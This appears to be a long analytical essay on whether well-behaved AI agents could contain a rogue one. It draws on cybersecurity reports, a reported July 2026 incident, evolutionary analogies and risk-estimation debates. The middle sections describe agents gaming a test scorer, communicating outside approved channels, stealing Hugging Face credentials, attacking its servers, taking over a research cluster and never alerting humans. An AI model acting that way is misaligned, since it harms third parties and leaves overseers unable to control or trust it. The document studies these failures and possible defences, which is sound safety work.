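Computer security is the one domain where both attackers and defenders already use capable AI on a large scale. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes findings that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 24 November. The NCSC found that attackers were using AI agents with software designed to help organisations test their own defences, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

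The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were easy to detect because they were noisy, though future tools might be stealthier. So far, AI has mainly made it easier to find weaknesses that defenders neglected. An attacker who once had time to try only a few of a company's thousand computers can now try them all, and can find in minutes a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years.

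David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason may be that defenders have more to lose from an agent's mistakes. An attacker loses little if an agent fails to break into a hospital, but a defensive agent that shuts down the hospital's network by mistake could endanger patients.

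Attackers may not always use only familiar weaknesses. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute had built, even though the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. On 1 December the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". It advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Connecting fewer systems reduces *k*, the number of points to defend in the model above.

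### Thousands of flaws found, few marked fixed

Defenders have improved at finding flaws too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use, and lists these flaws in a public ledger. The projects' *maintainers*, who decide what to change, are often volunteers.

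The security company VulnCheck, which has followed the ledger critically, counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The table adds the earlier stages from *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Number |
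|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI had found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the reported flaws were marked fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the number of possible flaws had grown by nearly 12,000 since 8 September, while the number marked fixed had grown by 15. At that rate, fixing the 4,866 flaws would take almost 50 years.

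The true repair rate is certainly higher, because Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

Some of the listed flaws may have been fixed without being counted as fixes. Between September and November, the number marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a report waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. That helps defenders if a maintainer finds it, but an attacker could also find it during the wait.

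A long list of open flaws also doesn't mean that attackers are using them. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported in early November that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries.

### Why repair needs coordination

An AI can search a program for flaws without anyone's help, but fixing one usually depends on several people. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, the maintainer has to accept a change that doesn't break anything else, and everyone who uses the program has to install the new version. The SQL Slammer worm spread because many administrators had not installed the patch.

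Suppose 1,000 companies use a program with a serious flaw. The maintainer fixes it in a day, and 95% of the companies install the fix within a week. Fifty companies are still exposed, and an attacker needs only one. Publishing the fix may also help the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

More AI defenders would not necessarily shorten the wait. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and it described human capacity to validate them as the bottleneck. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's new opt-in scanning service passes more of that work to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. One project is a small sample, but each false report takes a maintainer's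 time.

Repair can be much faster where one organisation has the staff and authority to do it. Martin reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, is open source, but its well-organised developers patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. AI can help fix flaws as well as find them.

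Outnumbering a rogue AI therefore helps the defenders less when each of them can repair only its own systems. LeCun's good AIs might find every flaw that a rogue AI could use and still lack permission to fix most of them. Automatic updates partly solve this, because people who turn them on give permission in advance. But whoever controls the updates has access to every computer that installs them, so a rogue AI that took over the update system could attack all those computers at once.

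## Do AI agents stop a defector among them or join it?

LeCun's argument depends on well-behaved AIs opposing any defector they come across. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI had the chance to do so when they found an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to help attack Hugging Face, and investigators found no agent that warned a human.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning.

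### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave a message where other agents could read it, and asked for ideas.

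Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The number of agents posting had doubled about every half hour, but only 23 more joined them in the next three hours. Many of the later members came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. By 13 July the board had about 1,200 members, who had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without solving it. After reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the text. So they began joint projects to fool the scorer, and some hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read private data on Hugging Face's servers.

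Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had been taking part in the attack, but the share now rose rapidly to over 90%. That figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some may have joined only briefly.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the text, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

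### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons recorded by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or the records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain computers or credentials that the group could use | 66 |
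| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| Reset the program they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Help their peers or the group | 21 |

Most of the agents therefore expected the attack to help with their own tasks. But the board influenced that expectation too, by passing on the mistaken belief about the scorer. The agent that started the board gave its notes, including this mistake, to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. The newer agent then organised hundreds of others to work on the problem.

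Agents also treated the others' actions as a reason to continue. One noted that the attack went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four causes of the incident, along with cheating to get a better score, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, and communicating without authorisation.

Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. The organisers looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments that might end their runs early. One agent with a large budget hesitated but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. Although each agent had its own task, Wijk and colleagues noticed none of the free-riding that can weaken groups of cancer cells or microbes.

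*OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. Such training might have stopped some of the 25 agents that cited an assignment. It would do less to stop agents that joined because they had read about something useful.

### Refusals, and no calls for help

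A few agents refused to take part in some or all of the attack. One called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that some agents "walked away" from the collective. Their refusals slightly reduced the number of attackers but did not stop the rest.

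Agents could restrain one another. One asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, or manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed. But most of the board's rules protected its own projects, by letting agents claim a job, veto a change to shared files or tell others to hold off.

The same habit of deferring to the board could also weaken an agent's scruples. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

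A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no easy way to report anything and did not look for one. Honeybees police each other's eggs because they gain from it and can act at once. These agents could see the wrongdoing just as clearly, but nobody had given them a reason to report it or an obvious person to tell.

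### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process shut them down. By early that day, the eleven agents that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were no longer active. Hugging Face locked out the remaining attackers on 13 July.

OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July, the day after a security alert led it to investigate. By then, agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers.

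An internal team had already seen agents using a message board in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to an improvised board but decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. As at Société Générale, people noticed parts of the problem without connecting them.

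### How far the evidence goes

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards turned off for the test. OpenAI had trained some agents to work together on shared tasks, and believes that the unauthorised communication resulted from that training. Models from other developers might behave differently.

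The tasks also made cheating more likely. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so at most about 15 of the other 700 came up there. Agents would have had much less reason to look for help if they could have received credit for reporting that they thought a task was impossible.

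Most agents never found the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that took part were at most 6% of the total, and the 700 attackers at most 3.5%. Nobody knows how the others would have reacted. The agents that found the board had often been looking for ways to cheat already, so they were not a fair sample of well-behaved agents.

The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. These AI analysts made mistakes, some of them unnoticed for a while, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts lied, but could not rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

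The main numbers are more reliable than the reasons in the table. The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to agents in their collection, so they probably had records of nearly all the agents involved. Classifying why an agent acted takes much more judgement, and they did not have time to check the results closely.

### Neither a lone rogue nor separate defections

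No single agent led the others astray. The agent that started the board was asking for help, and others had set up a less popular board five hours earlier, so switching off the founder would probably have changed little. But the board also had no well-behaved majority that could have contained a defector.

Something raised the odds of joining for nearly all the agents at once, so their decisions were not independent. If each of the 533 had decided separately, with a 20% chance of joining, about 107 would have joined, and the chance of more than 480 joining would have been practically zero.

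The agents may have failed in a correlated way, with the same weights and similar problems leading them to react alike to the news that the attack was working. Agents that had already joined may also have recruited others. The evidence suggests a mixture. Almost all of the 100 agents in the table wanted information about the scorer, which looks like a shared reaction. A quarter cited an assignment and a fifth cited a wish to help, which looks more like recruitment.

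An experiment could separate the effect of recruitment from the effect of shared weights and a shared situation. Researchers could tell one group of isolated agents that Hugging Face's data was accessible, and give a second group the same fact along with messages from agents already taking part. If both groups attacked equally often, the cause would be the shared weights and situation. If the second group attacked more often, the difference would measure the effect of recruitment.

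Whether the agents were recruited or shared a reaction affects which defence would work. Using different models might prevent a shared reaction, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined, so the problem was not confined to one model. Cutting the agents' communication would work against recruitment. It would also have limited the harm from a shared reaction, because the agents did things together that they probably could not have done alone.

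### How the group's structure affected the damage

The board let a discovery by one agent reach hundreds of others, but some agents had more influence than others. The newer agent that took over the founder's work sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. When the attack began to succeed, different agents became the attack's main coordinators.

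A group that depends on a few coordinators should be easier to disrupt. Activity fell sharply after the coordinators stopped on 12 July, but so many ordinary agents stopped with them that we can't separate the two effects. If only the coordinators had stopped, others might have replaced them, as had already happened once.

The board remained after its first members were gone, and after 13 July a new set of agents found it and adopted the first group's method for proving who had written a message. A defector that leaves instructions behind can keep recruiting after someone has switched it off, so defenders would also have to find and remove its messages.

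The board's early growth suggests another way to control such a group. Growth slowed within hours and picked up when OpenAI launched more agents, so the company was unknowingly supplying new members. Pausing launches would have limited the group's size even before anyone understood what it was doing.

### Ideas that spread like resistance genes

Chassang argues that the agents' ideas multiplied during the attack, though nobody reported that the agents made full copies of themselves. He compares this with bacteria exchanging genes. A bacterium inherits most of its DNA from its parent, but it can also pick up a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA, from a neighbour, sometimes of a different species. Plasmids often carry genes for antibiotic resistance, so resistance can spread much faster than the bacteria that first had it. Agents can likewise pass on a useful method or a persuasive idea through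 text, code or files.

Like bacteria, the agents had two kinds of inheritance. The board's contents were like plasmids, which bacteria can pass to one another, and the model's weights were like the rest of a bacterium's DNA. When OpenAI erased the first board, it removed the messages but not the model's tendency to write them, and agents were communicating again within about two days. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

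Chassang argues that agents learn from weak safeguards how to get round them, much as antibiotic doses too weak to kill bacteria favour the resistant ones. Doctors also hold some antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria have little chance to adapt to them. He suggests similarly keeping some of the most capable models out of general use, so that defenders have monitors that rogue agents have never encountered.

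The comparison is limited because a plasmid spreads without persuasion, whereas an agent can read a message and reject it. Messages can also be wrong, like the warning about the scorer that sent hundreds of agents after a check that did not exist. Instances of the same model may also be unusually easy to recruit. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the writer and the reader were so alike.

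Because agents can plan, Chassang also compares them with insurgents, who survive by hiding in a larger population. Governments fighting insurgents depend on what civilians are willing to tell them. He therefore proposes training agents to recognise misconduct by other agents, keep the evidence and report it. In July, no agent sent a report.

### The farming game

Chassang mainly asks whether well-behaved agents could keep a population aligned by refusing to deal with the rest. He studies this with a game in which half the agents grow barley and half grow hops. Each is paired with a grower of the other crop, and if both agree to trade, they make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Agents that invest more win more of the new farms, which inherit those agents' rules.

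Generosity to humans therefore slows an agent's growth. Chassang compares four kinds of agent that all begin by sharing:

- An *altruist* gives humans at least half its beer and trades with anyone.
- An *altruistic enforcer* does the same but refuses partners who don't commit to giving at least 40%.
- A *norm enforcer* also refuses partners who don't enforce such rules themselves.
- A *pragmatic norm enforcer* applies the strict rules only while sharing is common.

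Altruists lose to selfish agents because both find partners equally easily. If an altruist gives away half its beer, a selfish agent that keeps all of its own can invest twice as much.

Altruistic enforcers have a less obvious weakness, which is that one of them loses nothing if it keeps sharing but stops checking its partners. The others check only whether it shares, so they still trade with it. Such lax agents can become common, and selfish agents then have someone to trade with. Norm enforcers prevent this by also refusing to trade with lax agents.

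### Why strict enforcers resist rare defectors but lose in the long run

Let *u* be the share of selfish agents in a population where everyone else is a norm enforcer, and let *s* be the share of beer that the enforcers give to humans. Selfish agents can trade only with each other, and so can enforcers. If each successful trade gives each partner one unit of beer, their average investments are

selfish agent: *u*

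norm enforcer: (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*).

With *s* = 50% and *u* = 1%, a selfish agent invests 0.01 on average and an enforcer invests 0.495, so the selfish agents soon disappear. The two invest equally when *u* is one third, and above that the selfish agents grow faster.

The thresholds are lopsided. Selfish agents need just over a third of the population to take over from enforcers, but enforcers need more than two thirds to take over from selfish agents. Chassang calculates how likely a single newcomer's type is to replace a population of *N* in each direction:

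one selfish agent among enforcers: 1/(2 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹

one enforcer among selfish agents: [(1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*)]ᴺ⁻¹.

With *N* = 10 and *s* = 50%, a selfish agent succeeds about 2.6% of the time and an enforcer about once in 20,000 attempts. If rare mutations turn enforcers into selfish agents as often as they turn selfish agents into enforcers, then in the long run enforcers will be in charge only about 0.2% of the time.

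But "eventually" can mean a very long time. In a population of 100, one selfish agent's chance of taking over is about four in a billion billion. If defectors were rare and appeared one at a time, norm enforcement could hold for as long as anyone needed it to. It is much weaker if many agents change at once, as they did at OpenAI.

In the mathematical version, pragmatic norm enforcers stop sharing and trade with anyone when they are in the minority, so selfish agents cannot outgrow them. Once they form a large enough majority, they exclude selfish agents and share again. With *s* = 50%, they can safely begin to share when they make up two thirds of the population. Chassang proves that, as mutations become very rare, in a population of pragmatic and selfish agents, the pragmatic ones are in full control at least half the time.

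The drawback of this resilience is that humans receive nothing from pragmatic agents that are in the minority. The agents also need to know how common sharing is. If a defector could falsify that information, it might persuade them to stop enforcing the rules.

### A simulation with 100 farms

Chassang then ran the game with language-model agents. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making every decision. Every agent had a short written list of principles, which its trading partner could read before agreeing to trade. After each round, 40 farms changed hands, and the agents revised their principles based on what had happened. Each farm also had a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch.

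All 100 farms began with the same principles, and Chassang ran each version ten times. The pragmatic agents were more generous here than in the mathematical version because their rules required them to give humans 30% even when a partner did not share.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
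| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The second column shows Chassang's measure of alignment, averaged over the whole run. Stricter enforcement raised alignment, but norm enforcers gave humans hardly any more beer than altruistic enforcers did, because they refused so many trades that they made less beer. Pragmatic enforcers gave humans about 25% more beer than norm enforcers did, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

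Sharing declined in every version, even though all the agents started with a rule to give humans half. It averaged about 6% over the last 20 rounds in the first three versions. The pragmatic agents shared more throughout, but their sharing also declined.

Most of the agents moved away from their commitments to humans gradually, rather than suddenly turning selfish. The commitments became weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best. There are far more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it exactly, so frequent revision tended to weaken the population's principles. Chassang chose high rates of change to keep the simulation affordable, and a population that revised its principles less often might stay aligned for longer.

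All this enforcement works only if agents can read each other's principles and defectors need to trade. Neither condition held on OpenAI's message board. Agents there could not inspect each other's goals, and one accidentally posted under another's name. More importantly, the attackers had what the others wanted. A selfish farmer that nobody trades with makes no beer, but an agent that refused to join the attack gave up the group's discoveries, while the group lost only one of its hundreds of helpers. Excluding rogue agents would work only if the well-behaved ones controlled something the rogues need, such as computing power or access to tools.

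## Can the record of past defectors give odds for a rogue AI?

One message board and a simulation of 100 farms cannot show how often a defector wins. There are far more recorded cases of cancer, invasive species and lone attackers, but the odds we derive from them for a rogue AI can be tiny or large, depending on what we divide the number of cases by.

### Per cell or per person

Erten, Tollis and Kokko (2025), in *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences*, use an estimate of 37 trillion cells for a 70 kg person. Worldwide, about 22% of men and 21% of women develop cancer during their lives, according to *Global Patterns and Trends in Lifetime Risks*. If each of those people has one cancer that began in one cell, about one cell in 170 trillion starts a cancer. Rich countries have higher rates. In Denmark, *Sex differences in cancer incidence and survival* found a lifetime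 risk of 35% for men and 29% for women, counting only cancers that both sexes can get. Even at 35%, only about one cell in 106 trillion starts a cancer.

So although a cell almost never starts a cancer, at least one person in five gets one. Rates of misbehavior by AI agents can also be low per run but high per company. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 runs, or at most about one in 20,000, triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. No real conversation triggered the most serious kind of alert. But *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey in which about two thirds of companies had seen an agent act outside its intended role.

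Acting out of scope is not the same as triggering OpenAI's alert, but the two figures could both be right even if it were. If one run in 20,000 produced a case, a company would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one after about 21,000 runs.

A manager deciding whether to use an agent for one job needs the defection rate per run. To assess the claim that one rogue AI is enough, we need the chance that any defector anywhere takes over within some period. We have only one civilisation, so we can't observe how often civilisations fall to rogue AIs. The estimate has to combine the chance that an instance defects, the chance that a defector succeeds, the number of instances, and how correlated their failures are.

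### Failures too rare for a test to catch

Even the rate per request is hard to measure before release. If a model handles 1,000 test requests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. At a billion requests a day, that rate would mean three million daily failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each request is to cause a failure. A model that nearly always refuses a request may still give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers use the most dangerous requests in the test to project how dangerous the worst ones would be in a larger batch. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of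 the true risk.

If request *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure among *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

A few dangerous requests can account for most of this risk, so an average rate may predict it poorly. The forecasting method also assumes that test requests resemble real ones and that the model treats both the same way, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently.

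### Do larger animals get more cancer?

If every unit has the same chance of defecting, a larger population should have more defectors. Cancer fits this pattern within a species, since taller people and larger dogs get more of it. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that the pattern seemed to vanish between species, which is now called *Peto's paradox*. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) repeats his example of mice, which have about a thousandth as many cells as people and live less than a thirtieth as long, but whose risk of cancer is not markedly different.

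Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives a formula for the risk that we would expect if all species' cells were equally well protected:

*K* ≈ *Dt*⁶,

where *K* is the risk, *D* is body size and *t* is lifespan. The sixth power appears because most cancers need five or six mutations, and a longer life allows more time for each. With 1,000 times as many cells and 30 times the lifespan, people should have about 700 billion times the risk of mice.

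Researchers have since tested the paradox on large collections of records, mostly from zoos. Vincze's team used data on 110,148 mammals from 191 species and found that the risk of dying from cancer barely changed with body size. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) analysed 16,049 post-mortem examinations across 292 species and found slightly more tumours in larger species, with an increase of about two percentage points for each tenfold rise in weight. *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, found more cancer in larger species in all four groups, and concluded that the paradox is false.

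The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Vincze and colleagues included a cancer only if a vet thought it had contributed to the animal's death, and a tumour that would kill a mouse might not harm an elephant. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed several of the datasets with Bayesian methods, which show how uncertain each estimate is. It found that larger mammal species had more cancers but fewer deaths from cancer.

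Small samples also make cancer rates uncertain. If one animal in 20 had cancer, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Dujon and colleagues tested how much this matters by shuffling the sample sizes among species while keeping each species' cancer rate the same. The link between body size and cancer in mammals held up in 42 of 50 simulations. They consider the paradox unresolved.

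Lynch distinguishes a strict version of Peto's paradox from a relaxed one. The strict version, that a species' size makes no difference to its cancer risk, is false if Butler and colleagues are right. The relaxed version, that large species get less cancer than their size would predict, still holds. Cancer probably increases with the number of cells, but far less than proportionally.

### Can defences keep up with growth?

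Large species must therefore have better protection per cell. Butler's team estimated how much body size had changed over each species' evolution. Among birds and mammals of the same size, those whose ancestors had changed more in size had less cancer. Given the Asian elephant's history, the team predicted a 56% lower cancer rate, about what they would expect for an animal a tenth of its weight. They found no such effect in amphibians or reptiles.

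Elephants' ancestors had millions of years to improve their defences against cancer, but breeders created most European dog breeds within the last 200 years. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (da Silva, 2026) predicts that the share of deaths due to cancer in these breeds rises from 17% at 10 kg to 29% at 50 kg. Breeds more than 500 years old live about 1.3 years longer than modern ones of the same weight. Da Silva suggests that the defences of large modern breeds have not caught up with their size. The evidence is tentative, because only three of the old breeds had cancer data.

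AI populations are growing far faster than any animal lineage did. Suppose a company goes from running a million AI instances to running 100 million, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of defecting. The average number of defectors rises from one to 100. To keep the average at one, the company would have to cut the chance per instance to one in 100 million as it expanded.

Engineers can fix a weakness without waiting for evolution, but they still have to notice it and accept the drawbacks of the fix. The older dog breeds have smaller litters, which da Silva interprets as a trade-off for better protection against cancer. Extra checks similarly make AI agents slower or more expensive, and a company in a hurry to expand may delay them.

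### A million instances with a one-in-a-million chance

So far we have assumed that instances defect independently. Cells come fairly close to this, because most cancer mutations arise in one cell at a time, but instances with the same weights may defect together. The table shows how much this matters for a million instances, each with a one-in-a-million chance of defecting. In the middle column, the instances form 1,000 groups of 1,000, and the members of each group defect together or not at all.

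| Outcome | All independent | 1,000 groups of 1,000 | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one defects | 63% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| At least ten defect | 1 in 9 million | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| All defect | Effectively zero | Effectively zero | 1 in a million |
| Average number of defectors | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is the same in every column, so knowing the rate per instance is not enough to tell these situations apart. As in the comparison of one developer with ten, independence is the most dangerous case if one defector is enough for takeover, and the safest if takeover needs many.

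Failures of real AI systems seem to be far from independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of agents that ran on the same model. Both agents failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were unrelated. If the two agents were equally reliable, each failed on about 38% of missions, and when one failed, the other also failed about 95% of the time. Some of the agents passed work to each other, which could spread a mistake, but agents also tended to fail together when neither saw the other's output. Using models from different companies reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

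People who work independently can still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Researchers recently repeated it with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found many shared failures. The same paper cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against measuring diversity by counting companies or model families, and recommends testing whether the models fail together.

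To estimate the risk from a million instances, we need to know roughly how many independent groups they form. That number probably depends on whether the fault comes from one user's instructions or from training.

### Cases missing from the record

Past cases are also a biased sample. Natural selection has, over a long time, removed animals with poor defences against cancer. AI populations have not been through that process, so a rogue AI would probably be contained less often than cancer is in animals.

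The same bias affects human history. If an invention had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to record it. Survivors will always find a history without extinction, whether the danger was small or they were lucky.

Undetected defectors distort the rates too. In September 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report that AI companies were investigating at least tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not known to have caused harm. Days earlier, OpenAI had spoken of dozens. As with introduced species, leaving out harmless cases makes the rate of serious ones look too high. But some of the uncounted cases might be serious, since an agent that is good at hiding would be more dangerous and less likely to be counted.

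Well-defended systems are more likely to survive, so the record makes defectors look weaker than they would be against a new system. Famous disasters make them look stronger, as they do for rogue traders. Nobody has measured the size of either effect for AI, so we can't assume that the two cancel out.

### Which past cases resemble a rogue AI?

Even with an unbiased record, we would have to choose which past cases to use. A *reference class* is a set of past cases that we treat as similar to a new one. The *reference class problem*, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in 1949, is that any event belongs to many such classes, and these can give different probabilities.

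If we count a rogue AI as an introduced species, the tens rule suggests it has about a 1% chance of becoming a pest. If we compare it only with introduced mammals, the chance is about 50%. If we treat it as an attacker who wants to kill or injure at least four people, the US record gives a 6% chance of killing at least four. These rates are per species or per plot, and none of them measures the chance of taking over a civilisation.

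*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities from models and an event has no single true probability. That may be right, but a forecaster still has to choose a model and persuade others to accept it.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for AI that is more capable than people. The chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how one chooses and combines the classes. The AI's expected share of the resources that humans now control ranges from 5% to 60%. These figures are so much higher partly because AI could take control without killing everyone.

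One class is inventions that seemed threatening. None has caused human extinction, but that doesn't prove the risk is zero, so the estimate uses a standard formula that starts with an assumption about the risk and adjusts it as cases accumulate. With no extinctions after *n* inventions, the result is

0.5/(*n* + 1).

Seven inventions give about 6%, and 81 give about 0.6%. The answer therefore depends heavily on which inventions seem threatening enough to include.

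### For and against using past rates

Freitas-Groff defends the method by arguing that good forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. People are bad at judging very small probabilities by intuition, and past cases can at least suggest the right order of magnitude. Critics call the method "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. Most classes in the collection do not support a chance of extinction above 50%.

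Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can predict a driver's risk from similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group might change the estimate by 20%. They argue that extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event to be estimated this way. Animal extinctions, for example, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds no close analogies, and notes that experts' guesses run from 0% to almost 100%.

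A forecaster's track record is weak evidence that their odds for rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the other would score better. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without being found out.

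Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against treating a number from one reference class as *the* risk, especially when a government wants to use it to justify a costly policy. It is weaker against comparing several classes to see how much a conclusion depends on which one is chosen. They accept that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative lessons.

### How much can new evidence change the answer?

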